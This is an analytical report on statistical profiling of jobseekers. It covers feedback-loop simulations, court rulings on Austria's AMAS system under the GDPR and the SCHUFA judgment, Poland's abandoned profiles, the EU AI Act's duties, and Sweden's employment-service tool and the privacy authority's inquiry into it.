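Analysts adjusted the "fair" model so that it finds roughly the same share of long-term unemployed women as of long-term unemployed men. The original model gave women higher scores, which moved them up the queue for the good courses. The adjustment removed much of that advantage, and the gap in unemployment was wider. Zezulka and Genin also conclude that such adjustments make it harder to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their totals hardly differ with and without the adjustment. With five times as many places, the adjustment leaves women about a point worse off and men a point better off.

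The priority rule makes little difference here. Serving the people at highest risk first narrows the gender gap by only 0.2 or 0.3 points more than serving those at middling risk, and the totals are identical. This counts against the claim that skipping people with poor prospects is more efficient, but it gives little support to the opposite rule. Choosing the right programme for each person matters more. It lowers long-term unemployment by about 1.4 points with the existing places and by 3.7 with five times as many.

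The simulation probably overestimates those gains. It appears to use the same estimated effects to choose programmes and to calculate the results, which tends to inflate the benefit. It also assumes that a course would work just as well with five times as many participants. It covers a single round, without retraining the model, so it can predict what a new rule would do at first but not whether a feedback loop would follow.

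### A simulation of the long run

Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) do simulate retraining in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*. Their simulation is inspired by the Austrian system but uses entirely artificial people. Each person has two skills, and the average of the two determines their chance of finding a job. One group is weaker on average in the second skill. Employers see both skills, but the agency sees only the first skill and the person's group.

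At every step the agency uses its records of how long earlier jobseekers took to find work to sort people into high and low prospects. Those with high prospects get quick help and return to the job market at once. Those with low prospects spend five steps in training. Each round of help closes a fixed fraction $k$ of the distance between a person's skill and the maximum:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + k\,(x_{\max} - x)$$

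The records grow as the simulation runs, so the agency increasingly learns from outcomes it has influenced. Scher and colleagues compared four ways of distributing help: to everyone, only to those with low prospects, only to those with high prospects, and to everyone but with half the effect on people the model had wrongly classed as having low prospects. They simulated each with and without employers who favoured the stronger group, and with and without group membership as a predictor.

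No version produced a spiral in which the skill gap between the groups kept widening. The gap hardly changed, with one exception, when the model left out group membership. Including group membership narrowed the gap under all four ways of distributing help, though it never closed. But it also meant that 10 to 20% of the people classed as having low prospects actually had high ones, and would have been classed correctly if they had belonged to the other group. That share was roughly twice as high when employers were biased.

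Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. People classed as having low prospects get six rounds of improvement while the others get one, even in the version that Scher and colleagues call "balanced". A model that uses group membership puts more of the weaker group into the low class, so more of them get the long training, which the simulation assumes always works. If people in the low class got less help, as critics of the Austrian plan feared, the same model could easily have widened the gap. The gap narrowed least in the version closest to this, which helps only people with high prospects. Some of the narrowing may not be an improvement, because the simulation measures the gap only among people still looking for work. In the exception mentioned above, the gap shrank because the most skilled members of the stronger group had found jobs and left.

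The simulation also leaves out several of the feedback loops. In it, jobseekers never get discouraged, a long spell of unemployment does not deter employers, and people who find work never become unemployed again. Scher and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, not an analysis of any real system.

### What researchers have seen in working systems

The closest evidence of a self-fulfilling forecast comes from the Fribourg experiment. Jobseekers who were forecast a short spell of unemployment found work sooner if their caseworker had seen the forecast, so showing it helped make it come true. Arni and Körtner found the largest increase in follow-up meetings where the caseworker had also expected a short spell. Showing long forecasts had no such self-fulfilling effect, so the experiment provides no evidence that people stayed unemployed because a model predicted they would.

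If the canton had retrained its model on these cases, the new version would have predicted that people with good prospects leave unemployment even faster. Part of the reason for their faster exits, though, was the extra attention they received. The trial lasted only from September 2013 to April 2014, and Arni and Körtner report no retraining. Its entry in the American Economic Association's registry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), dates from twelve years after it ended, so readers cannot check the results against a plan registered in advance.

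Caseworkers can also damage the data, as happened in Fribourg. The model there relied on their answers about each jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and applications. They largely refused to complete the questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory, and even then some entries were late or missing.

The oldest systems have rarely been retrained, so their effects on jobseekers have had little chance to shape their later predictions. Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007), a report for the US Department of Labor, found that 17 of the 53 state agencies had never updated their models and 29 had never revised them. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Unemployment Insurance* (2007) that little was known about the programme's effectiveness because there were no current studies. Even without retraining,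 a model can lead agencies to withhold help from the same people year after year.

No published study appears to have followed a profiling system through several rounds of retraining. The swings between two values, the self-confirming gap and the long-run trends all come from theory or simulation. The real effects may be modest, because past help distorts a group's recorded risk by the share of the group that got help, multiplied by the effect of that help. In the Swiss data, job search programmes reached 18% of people and raised their risk by 3.4 points, shifting the recorded risk by about 0.6 points. Vocational courses had a much larger effect but reached only about 1% of people, so they shifted it even less. The distortion could be greater in groups that got most of the places, and these figures leave out ordinary counselling. Still, the 20-point gap between North and South requires very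 effective help that is available to everyone in one district and nobody in the other.

### How an agency could detect a loop

Checking forecasts against outcomes will not reveal a self-confirming loop, because the loop makes the forecasts accurate. To detect one, an agency first has to record, for every jobseeker, the score, the model version, whether the caseworker saw the score, and what help followed. Without these records, it cannot tell jobseekers who already had good prospects from those it helped.

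The agency also needs a group of people whom the model does not influence. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes setting aside such a *hold-out* group and fitting each new model to the group's outcomes. The agency must create this group deliberately. It cannot use people who were scored but got no help, because their scores may be why they got none.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of introducing a model from the effect of retraining it. An agency could measure both by randomly assigning new jobseekers to three groups. Caseworkers would see no scores for the first group, scores from the original model for the second, and scores from the latest retrained version for the third. All three groups would need the same number of places per person. The difference between the first two groups would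 be the effect of using a model at all, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of retraining. Assigning whole offices would be safer, because a caseworker who sees scores for some clients may start to judge the others differently, but it would take more people.

A comparison group without scores would not have exposed the problem in South, because its members would still have been treated in the old way, which there meant helping nobody. To expose it, the agency has to give out some of the help by lottery. Zezulka and Genin also recommend building partial randomisation into such policies so that someone can check their effects afterwards. In South, comparing 100 people chosen by lot to receive help with 100 others would usually be enough to show that help works there. Real effects are smaller, so detecting them requires far larger groups. If about 40% of jobseekers become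 long-term unemployed, an agency needs roughly 9,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points.

An agency that already shows jobseekers their scores could test whether the scores discourage them by withholding scores from a random half and comparing how many applications each half sends. To test whether jobseekers adjust their questionnaire answers after learning how the score works, it could check whether the answers become less consistent with facts that nobody can adjust, such as past earnings.

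The agency would also need about four years for two rounds of retraining, because with a twelve-month target, each round takes a year to register people and another to follow their outcomes. After that, it should keep running a small lottery, because every new model is fitted to records that the previous model helped to shape.

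## What have courts decided, and did they judge the goal?

Nobody could run such tests on AMAS at full scale, because the Austrian data protection authority banned the system before the AMS required its advisers to use it. The dispute over the ban lasted five years and produced three court rulings. The judges considered whether the AMS could use the data and whether its advisers or the model determined which group a jobseeker went into, but not whether 90 days of work in seven months was the right outcome to predict.

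### The ban and its first reversal

The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers on 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from processing data for the system as of 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's supreme administrative court, set out the authority's reasons in its later judgment.

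Austrian law lets the AMS process jobseekers' data, including their sex and nationality, where this is essential to its tasks (JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* reprints the provision). But one reason the authority gave was that a profile is new information about a person, so parliament had to authorise profiling expressly.

The authority also considered AMAS an automated decision, which EU data protection law generally forbids. The AMS let its advisers make the final decision, but only in internal guidelines. The authority thought these guidelines did not bind the agency and that nobody outside it could enforce them. Advisers also had less time for each interview, so they might simply adopt the score.

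The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to start. It reasoned that AMS staff were already entitled to judge a jobseeker's prospects from the same facts, and that anyone who does so gives some facts more weight than others, with or without a computer. This is true, but the court overlooked that an odd weight in AMAS affects everyone in the country to whom the same model applies, rather than just one adviser's clients.

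The court accepted the agency's guidelines and training as sufficient to ensure that advisers, rather than the score, made the decision. If advisers adopted the score without thinking, they would be misusing the system, which the court treated as separate from whether the system was lawful. The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the EU Court of Justice to rule on a German case about credit scores.

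### When is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could argue that a score was only preparation and that the decision came later, when an employee looked at the score and acted on it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes scores of this kind. It calculates the probability that someone will make their payments and passes the result to banks, which decide whether to lend. Lenders also consider other factors, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

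On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if others rely on it heavily. The Court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was true of the score regardless of what the bank did afterwards. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly, which the score did because banks relied on it.

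The judges wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a rejected borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. And the bank could not explain the score, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes this as the end of a long debate among lawyers. The prohibition does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law allows it, or when the person has given explicit consent. A law that allows such decisions must include safeguards that at least let people give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in.

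These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025.

### The supreme court's answer

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof gave its judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It first considered whether the AMS needed an explicit statute, which Austrian law requires when an authority uses state power to interfere with data protection. The judges held that counselling jobseekers is not a use of state power, because the AMS cannot compel anyone in that role, jobseekers have no legal claim to a particular course, and no benefit sanction follows directly from the support plan that adviser and client draw up.

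This part of the judgment therefore depends on the score leading to an offer. A model that selects people for checks on their job search, like the one France Travail is testing, would be much harder to defend on the same grounds.

The looser rules of the GDPR applied instead. They require a law to describe the agency's task clearly, but not to mention every way of processing data for it. The judges found the AMS statute clear enough. They came closest to judging the choice of target when they called it obvious that an estimate of someone's prospects is relevant to efficient placement. This justifies making some estimate, but it applies equally whether the target is 90 days of any work or a permanent job at a decent wage.

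The GDPR also requires the processing to be proportionate to its aim. A court could have used this requirement to ask why the AMS chose those 90 days. But the judges did not examine proportionality further, noting that nobody disputed it and that they saw no problem with it themselves.

The agency could no longer rely on its main defence under Article 22, that advisers made the final decision on a jobseeker's group, because a bank also makes the final decision on a loan. The judges held that AMAS would be an automated decision if its score was decisive for the group and being in that group significantly affected the jobseeker. The lower court had not established how advisers would use the score or how much weight they would give to other information, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the 2020 ruling and sent the case back.

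Some accounts leave out the court's condition. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco write in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the score counted as an automated decision because it could influence which group a jobseeker went into. The court required more than a possible influence, and it did not decide whether the score was an automated decision. The answer mattered a great deal because the judges found nothing in the AMS statute that would authorise AMAS as an automated decision. They left the lower court to check whether another legal instrument did.

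### The 2025 ruling, and why AMAS stayed dead

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining how advisers were meant to use the score. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing them, and the court found them "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their own assessment differed, according to the ruling as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Their training covered factors that were not in the model, such as motivation, debts and housing.

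Several safeguards supported this. Once an adviser had corrected a jobseeker's group, the system could not change it back. Managers could see how often advisers corrected groups and step in if an adviser always accepted the score. Each regional office had a person who checked implausible results, and jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation without exercising their own judgment. The court found no sign that AMS advisers would do so. But because the AMS had only piloted the system, the judges were mostly assessing rules and precautions rather than years of ordinary use. Caseworkers' reactions to scores in other countries have ranged from ignoring them to following them almost automatically, and one cannot tell from a guideline how AMS advisers would have reacted.

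The ruling also gives new detail on what each group would have received. People in the middle group could have used all the agency's services, while those in the low group would have had access to 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not to expensive specialist training. For an unemployed 55-year-old who needs a new trade, the missing 5 to 10% may include the only measure that would help.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The authority could still bring an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU research agency's database. Austrian law allows six weeks for this. No appeal appears to have been reported, and the Austrian press treated the annulment of the ban as final.

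Eurofound also writes that the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS, but the AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in the autumn of 2020. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, explains that the agency did so because the ban covered storing the data as well as using it. The deletion destroyed almost all of a development worth about €2.5 million. Kopf ruled out reviving the system, because too much time had passed and the agency would now probably use AI instead of the old regression models.

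PPC Land reports instead that a voluntary pilot continued while the case went on. Kopf's account is more credible, because he was describing his own agency's loss. His account also makes it unlikely that the Austrian profiling described as "mostly digital" in the 2025 European survey is AMAS. The agency deleted its work a few months before a court first annulled the ban, so the authority's order ended the system for good, even though the courts eventually rejected the order.

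### Poland's three profiles

In Poland, by contrast, the state lost in court, and profiling ended as a result. From 2014, employment offices had to put every registered unemployed person into one of three "help profiles". A clerk interviewed each jobseeker and entered the answers into a computer. The software combined them with registration data and awarded points for the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work. Officials had set the points by judgment, so this was not a statistical model, but it raised much the same legal problems.

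The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, investigated the system soon after it started and published the approximate shares in each profile.

| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I: close to the labour market | 2% | Mainly job placement, with training or other support in justified cases |
| II: in need of support | 65% | Almost all programmes, including training, work placements and subsidies |
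| III: furthest from work | 33% | Mainly special programmes, social employment and services from outside contractors |

Like the Austrian plan, Poland's priority rule gave the middle group the widest choice of help, but Poland applied it more harshly. A third of the unemployed had no access to most ordinary programmes. The law tied each form of help to a profile, so if someone in the third profile wanted a training course, the clerk had to change their profile first.

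Polish clerks were allowed to change the computer's result, but they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Panoptykon attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In Catalonia, where staff could also correct the result, they changed about one in five. The Polish figure shows that a right to override a score may hardly ever lead to a different decision. It does not prove that clerks followed the computer against their better judgment, since they may have agreed with it. Polish jobseekers had no proper way to appeal against a profile, and anyone who refused to be profiled could lose their status as unemployed.

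Jobseekers also could not see how the computer awarded points. Panoptykon had to go to court to get the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later criticised the profiling as ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination.

The Polish ombudsman, meanwhile, had taken the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal in case K 53/16. The Tribunal ruled on 6 June 2018 that part of the law was unconstitutional. Poland's constitution requires a statute to set out what personal information the state may demand from people. The employment act had left this to a minister, who listed the information in a regulation. The Tribunal gave parliament a year to fix this.

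Parliament could easily have repaired the constitutional fault by moving the list of data from the regulation into the act, without changing the profiles, the points or the exclusion of the third group. The government decided to abandon profiling instead, and parliament repealed it in 2019. By then the audit office, the ombudsman and many local employment offices had criticised the scheme, and their objections probably influenced the decision more than the constitutional fault did.

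### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems whether or not anyone sues. Its third annex lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing or withdrawing these. The Act's preamble lists protection in case of loss of employment as an example. A model that helps decide who gets a training course is therefore probably covered, though an agency might argue that a counselling interview is not an "essential" service.

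The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, for instance because they only prepare a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. An employment service therefore could not avoid the Act by arguing, as the AMS successfully did in 2025, that an adviser makes the final decision.

A profiling system might still fall outside the Act if it uses a simpler method. The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, which would exclude the Polish points system. Guidelines from the European Commission also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, so an Austrian-style model might avoid duties that apply to the Flemish random forest, although both sort jobseekers in the same way and for the same purpose.

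The duties include checking the training data, managing risks and ensuring human oversight, which *Wer überwacht die KI?* (Schöbel, 2026) discusses for universities. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system.

The Act requires the developer's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and to give reasons for the main design choices. This is one of the less noticed duties, but it addresses the choice of goal more directly than any of the court rulings. If it had applied to AMAS, the developers would have had to write down why they chose 90 days in seven months. The Act does not require the reasons to be good, and the documentation goes to the supervisory authorities, not the public.

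The date the duties start depends on whether a system is new. Under the 2024 text, they began on 2 August 2026, but public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless they change the design significantly. The older Flemish and Dutch systems can thus continue for now, though the agencies would have to consider whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for new systems to December 2027 at the latest. If the postponement took effect in time, an agency that introduces a model in December 2026 has another year to comply. Otherwise, it must comply from the start.

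### Which legal questions reach the goal?

One way to see whether a ruling judged the goal is to imagine that the agency had chosen a different one. For example, the AMS could have predicted permanent jobs instead of 90 days of any work, or planned to spend most on the low group instead of the middle one.

| Legal question | What courts decided | With another target or priority rule |
|---|---|---|
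| Authority to process data | Sufficient in Austria, insufficient in Poland | Same result |
| Human involvement | A score can be a decision, but the AMAS score was not | Same result for another target; the priority rule could matter |
| Transparency | The right to an explanation depends on Article 22 | Same result for another target; the priority rule could matter |
| Discrimination | No ruling on AMAS's weights or on the Polish points | Result could differ |

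The priority rule matters to human involvement because Article 22 applies only if the decision affects people significantly. If all three groups had received the same help, the score would have made little difference to anyone. Judges therefore have to find out what help each group gets to measure the effect on people, but they do not have to decide whether the right people get the most.

The test also gives agencies an odd incentive, because the more advisers rely on a score, the more likely it is to count as a forbidden automated decision, however accurate it is. An inaccurate score that advisers often overrule is legally safer. An agency that wants advisers to follow an accurate score needs a law that permits this and includes safeguards. Asking parliament for such a law would at least give its members a chance to discuss what the score should predict.

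The courts' treatment of human involvement also affects what jobseekers can learn about their scores. In a case about credit scores, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision only if the score was decisive for an actual decision about them, not if someone merely might have used it. By the same reasoning, once a court finds that advisers really decide, jobseekers lose their GDPR right to learn the logic behind their score, though they can still ask for the personal data that the agency holds. The AI Act partly fills this gap, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system.

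Even a full explanation of a jobseeker's score would not justify the goal. The AMS could tell a woman that her score was low because of her age and long absence from work, and she could check those facts. She would still not know why the agency measures prospects by days of unsubsidised work.

Discrimination law goes further, but courts have tested this area least. European law generally allows a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage only if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. AMAS would count Hanna, who left the register to look after her father, as a failure. It would do the same with others who stop working to care for relatives, and most of these carers are women. If a court accepted this as a disadvantage, it could ask what aim the AMS's definition of success was meant to serve and whether another definition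 would have served it as well.

But such a case would be difficult to bring. A woman would first have to show that the classification harmed her, yet a lower score can move her into the group with the most support, as the group figures showed. She would also need to know how the model works, which is hard when an agency has published the weights of only one of 96 models.

### Should judges decide what the model predicts?

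Judges have good reason not to rule on goals. An employment service must decide how to share public money between people like Otto, who faces years without work, and people like Karl, who would gain more from counselling. Voters can remove a government that decides this badly, but they cannot remove a court. Judges also see one dispute at a time, so if they ordered the AMS to give an older jobseeker an expensive course, they would not see who lost a place because of it.

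No legislature chose these goals. Austria's parliament gave the AMS only general aims, and the agency and a contractor turned them into 90 days of employment in seven months and 180 days in two years. When a court declines to examine those figures out of respect for parliament, it is in practice deferring to the agency and its contractor.

This differs from most automated decisions in Austria. *Austria*, a survey of the country's law (Zußner, 2026), reports that authorities have so far used such decisions where fixed criteria lead to an unambiguous result. For example, the state pays family allowance automatically after a birth. Parliament has decided who is entitled to the money, and the computer only applies the rule. With AMAS, parliament listed the data and described the aims, but left others to choose how to use the data to pursue those aims.

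Defenders of the agency can fairly say that parliaments always leave details to officials and could hardly write 96 models into an act. Ministers can instruct the AMS, as they did on support for women and refugees, and parliament can question the ministers. But ministers can be held responsible only for choices that people know about, and the AMS gave the public no reason for choosing 90 days.

An older Austrian ruling suggests a better standard. According to Zußner, the Constitutional Court held in 1980 that an authority may use a computer to make decisions if each one can be traced back to the will of the responsible official, who need only approve the program beforehand. That case concerned formal administrative decisions and programs with fixed rules, so it does not directly cover AMAS. But if approving a program makes an official responsible for its results, it should also make someone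 responsible for choosing the outcome the program predicts.

The argument that no legislature chose the goal is weaker in other countries. The US Congress chose benefit exhaustion as the outcome to predict, and the Polish parliament specified in the employment act what help each profile could receive. The Polish statute excluded a third of the unemployed from most programmes, so a vote in parliament does not guarantee a good rule.

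Judges could review an agency's definition of success without choosing one themselves. They could ask the agency to explain how its definition serves the aims in its statute, and overturn the definition if the agency had no explanation, as courts often do with other administrative decisions. Such a review would not have settled whether the AMS should choose 90 days or 120, but the AMS would probably have had to offer more than "professional expertise" as its explanation.

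Someone would have to raise the question, and few people can. Data protection authorities can act without a complaint, but their job is to protect data, not to review labour market policy. Jobseekers care most about who gets the places, but Austrian law gives them no claim to any particular measure. If the AMS had given its last counselling place to Karl, Otto would have struggled to get a court to examine why.

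## What have audits found, and who should set the goal?

Auditors can examine how an agency allocates programme places without waiting for a jobseeker to sue. Sweden's National Audit Office, Riksrevisionen, has examined the employment service several times since 2020. In November 2026, the Swedish privacy authority opened an inquiry into the statistical assessment tool that largely determines who gets a place on Rusta och matcha, the programme in which private providers guide or train jobseekers. The earliest of the Riksrevisionen audits describes the problem the tool was meant to solve.

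### Uneven help before the tool

Riksrevisionen finished its report on caseworkers on 20 February 2020. Regeringen's *Riksrevisionens rapport om effektiviteten i förmedlingsverksamheten* (2020), the Swedish government's response to parliament, reprints it. The auditors combined employment records with a survey of caseworkers' attitudes. They compared caseworkers within the same office and allowed for differences between their clients.

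Some caseworkers granted training and outside help far more often than others. If all of them had used outside providers as often as the top quarter did, the agency would have made twice as many decisions to use them. Caseworkers who thought well of outside providers used them more, but their clients did no better. Caseworkers who believed in encouraging people to search for jobs got more of them into work. The auditors calculated that if every caseworker believed in this as strongly as the top quarter, about 4% more jobseekers would have a job after two years. They expected the real effect to be smaller, because some of these people would take jobs that others would have got.

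The audit left out young people, people whose disabilities reduced their capacity to work, and participants in the programme for newly arrived immigrants. Its results may therefore not apply to many of the jobseekers with the weakest prospects.

The agency had an assessment tool at the time, but caseworkers seldom used it. Riksrevisionen recommended distributing expensive help more uniformly and accurately, possibly by making greater use of such tools. The government replied that it had already told the agency to develop more uniform and accurate assessments.

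An agency can make uniform decisions in pursuit of almost any goal, even an arbitrary one such as giving places only to people born in odd-numbered months. The auditors named a goal only in passing, saying that a better distribution would give more of the help to people who benefit more from it. The tool that the agency introduced later that year does not estimate how much anyone would benefit.

### How the tool decides who is too near or too far

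*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the agency's letters to jobseekers, describes how the tool worked in its first years. The tool used a neural network, a model that passes data through many layers of simple calculations. It was trained on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers collected over ten years. Its 26 variables included age, education, past unemployment, and income and unemployment levels in the person's postal area. They also included gender, which Swedish law kept out of the model that Desiere and colleagues described in 2019.

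The network estimates the probabilities of 14 different employment statuses. The agency uses two of them:

$$p = p_{\text{permanent}} + p_{\text{fixed-term or part-time}}$$

The sum is the person's estimated chance of having a job of either kind within six months. Adding the two probabilities treats all jobs as equally good. Suppose one jobseeker has a 30% chance of a permanent job and a 5% chance of a fixed-term or part-time one, while another has chances of 5% and 35%. The second has the higher total, 40% against 35%. If a fixed-term or part-time job counted half as much, the first would have the higher total, 32.5% against 22.5%. The agency could make that change without new data or a new model, because the network already estimates the two probabilities separately.

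The tool then combines $p$ with $d$, the number of days the person has been unemployed:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{too near the job market} & \text{if } p > u(d) \\ \text{too far from the job market} & \text{if } p < l(d) \\ \text{suitable for Rusta och matcha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both the upper limit $u$ and the lower limit $l$ rise with time out of work, steeply at first and then more slowly. So a person with a 40% chance of finding work can count as too near the job market after two weeks but as suitable some months later.

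The agency assumes that people above the upper limit need little help and that those below the lower limit need more than the programme offers. The network only forecasts employment, so it does not test this assumption. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the limits are supposed to select those most likely to find work through the programme while keeping enrolment within volume goals tied to the budget. The agency adjusts the limits from time to time.

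To illustrate what an adjustment can involve, suppose that 10,000 people have been unemployed for the same length of time and that the limits are 10% and 50%. The budget then falls from 7,000 places to 5,500.

| Chance of work within six months | People | Original limits | Upper limit cut to 40% | Lower limit raised to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1,000 | Too far | Too far | Too far |
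| 10% to 20% | 1,500 | Place | Place | Too far |
| 20% to 40% | 4,000 | Place | Place | Place |
| 40% to 50% | 1,500 | Place | Too near | Place |
| Over 50% | 2,000 | Too near | Too near | Too near |
| Total places | | 7,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

Both changes save the same number of places by excluding 1,500 people, and neither affects the accuracy of the forecasts. One excludes people who have a fair chance of finding work soon, and the other excludes people who probably won't. The agency would tell those it excluded that they were too near the job market or too far from it, although nothing about them had changed.

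### Little room to disagree, and little to go on

The agency instructs caseworkers to follow the tool's recommendation in most cases. They have to contact a special working group within the agency to give a place to someone the tool has rejected. Some caseworkers are reluctant to do this because the group rarely allows exceptions.

Caseworkers using the Swedish tool of 2012 had to consider its result but did not have to follow it, and their decisions matched it in about half of cases. The newer arrangement removes most of their discretion, which addresses the inconsistency that the auditors criticised. Similar people in different towns should now get the same answer more often, but few caseworkers will correct the result if the agency sets a limit in the wrong place.

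Caseworkers see ten factors alongside each recommendation, and the letter to the jobseeker names four of them. The software writes this explanation and the agency tells caseworkers not to change it, but the letter presents the result as "our assessment". People who are refused a place get written reasons only if they ask.

The list of factors can mislead. Unemployment duration always comes first, even for people who have been out of work so long that it hardly affects the result. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, a method that builds a simple model to imitate the network on similar cases and then checks which facts matter in that model. LIME can give different explanations of the same forecast. It also explains only the forecast, while the decision also depends on the limits and the time out of work.

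*Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance of finding work. The tool classes this person as too near the job market. Age has lowered the estimated chance considerably, so the letter lists age as an important factor. A reader would conclude that being 50 helped make this person too employable for the programme, when it had the opposite effect.

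Sweden's social insurance agency explains its decisions better. In one letter about sickness benefit, it told a recipient that they had worked 24 hours a week for over three months, which showed they could work more than half-time. The recipient could reply that the hours were wrong, or that the work had been too much for them. A jobseeker who learns only that "age" and "city of residence" contributed to the decision has nothing to dispute. Swedish law lets people appeal against decisions that affect them more than insignificantly, but it is hard to write an appeal without knowing the grounds for the decision.

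One remedy proposed in the study is to rate each person's need for support on a scale from 0 to 10 and state the range that currently qualifies, such as 3 to 7. Jobseekers could then see how far they were from qualifying. If the agency kept the scale fixed, they could also see when it had narrowed the range to save money.

*Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, 2024) finds that the agency's managers lacked a thorough technical understanding of the system, and that pressure for efficiency often took priority over ethical questions and involving the people affected. It warns that the resulting decisions may not be in jobseekers' best interests. Accountability also suffers if caseworkers cannot explain a refusal and their managers do not understand the model, because there may be nobody who can tell a jobseeker the reason.

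### Older jobseekers and people with disabilities

Riksrevisionen's *Arbetssökande över 55 år*, published on 16 March 2021, examined how the agency treated jobseekers aged 55 to 64. They stay unemployed much longer on average, but caseworkers had seldom considered age when judging how much support someone needed. The auditors therefore welcomed the new tool, which includes age as one of its many factors. They thought that the law does not prevent the agency from taking age into account, but that the agency might have to explain to caseworkers how this fits with equal treatment.

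However, a tool with two limits does not necessarily give older people more help. With the limits of 10% and 50% from the invented example, someone whose estimated chance falls from 55% to 45% because of age gains a place, while someone whose chance falls from 14% to 8% loses one. The auditors' favourable view makes sense for the second person only if the agency has something better to offer people it considers too far from the job market.

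The agency has offered separate support to long-term unemployed people in this position since March 2024, as Werket (2025) describes in a newsletter on how well it works in practice. Many people with disabilities may also need more than Rusta och matcha provides. Riksrevisionen's *Arbetsförmedlingens stöd till personer med funktionsnedsättning* (2025) finds that the agency's support is deficient for people whose disabilities reduce their capacity to work, and that the agency takes a long time to identify such disabilities. The delay could also affect the tool, because disability is one of the facts it uses. Someone whose disability is not yet on record may get too high an estimate and be refused a place as too near the job market.

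### The privacy authority's inquiry

IMY, the Swedish privacy authority, announced its inquiry in early November 2026, after tips from the public and reports in the media. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), IMY is asking five questions:

- Is the tool lawful?
- Is it necessary?
- How does it work?
- Does it make automated decisions?
- Has the agency told jobseekers how it uses their data?

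IMY planned to send six people to the agency for a full day on 24 November. Wallenrud (2026), in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, reports that the agency would have to demonstrate the tool live, with technicians, lawyers and managers available to answer questions. IMY would then interview caseworkers online over the following weeks. The interviews could show how caseworkers treat the recommendations in practice. The Austrian judges had to infer this mostly from guidelines and training plans.

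Much of the criticism comes from the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to Kollega's summary of its reporting, jobseekers do not find out that the agency has profiled them, the tool is inaccurate, caseworkers do not know how it works, and lawyers have resigned in protest. Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, adds the newspaper's claim that the tool, known as the "black box", discriminates against jobseekers. IMY does not appear to have published a decision on these allegations by early December 2026, and none of the three news reports quotes a reply from the agency.

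Earlier research partly supports the complaint about information. The agency has described the tool on its website and listed the types of data it uses, and its letters to people who get a place mention "statistics". But a person who is refused a place and does not ask for written reasons could easily miss all of this.

The claim of inaccuracy is harder to assess, because it could refer to the network's forecasts or to the recommendation. IMY or anyone else with the records can check the forecasts against who found work within six months. No record shows whether someone was "suitable", so to check the recommendation, the agency would have to find out what the programme does for people on either side of each limit. It could compare those just inside with those just outside, as the Flemish researchers did with counselling. If people just below the lower limit would gain as much as those just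 above the upper one, for example, the agency would have no stronger case for excluding the first group than the second.

The Swedish agency may be in a weaker position on automated decisions than its Austrian counterpart, whose advisers were free to depart from the score. A Swedish caseworker needs the agreement of a group to override a refusal, and the group rarely gives it. If this is still the practice, the tool looks more like SCHUFA's credit scores than AMAS.

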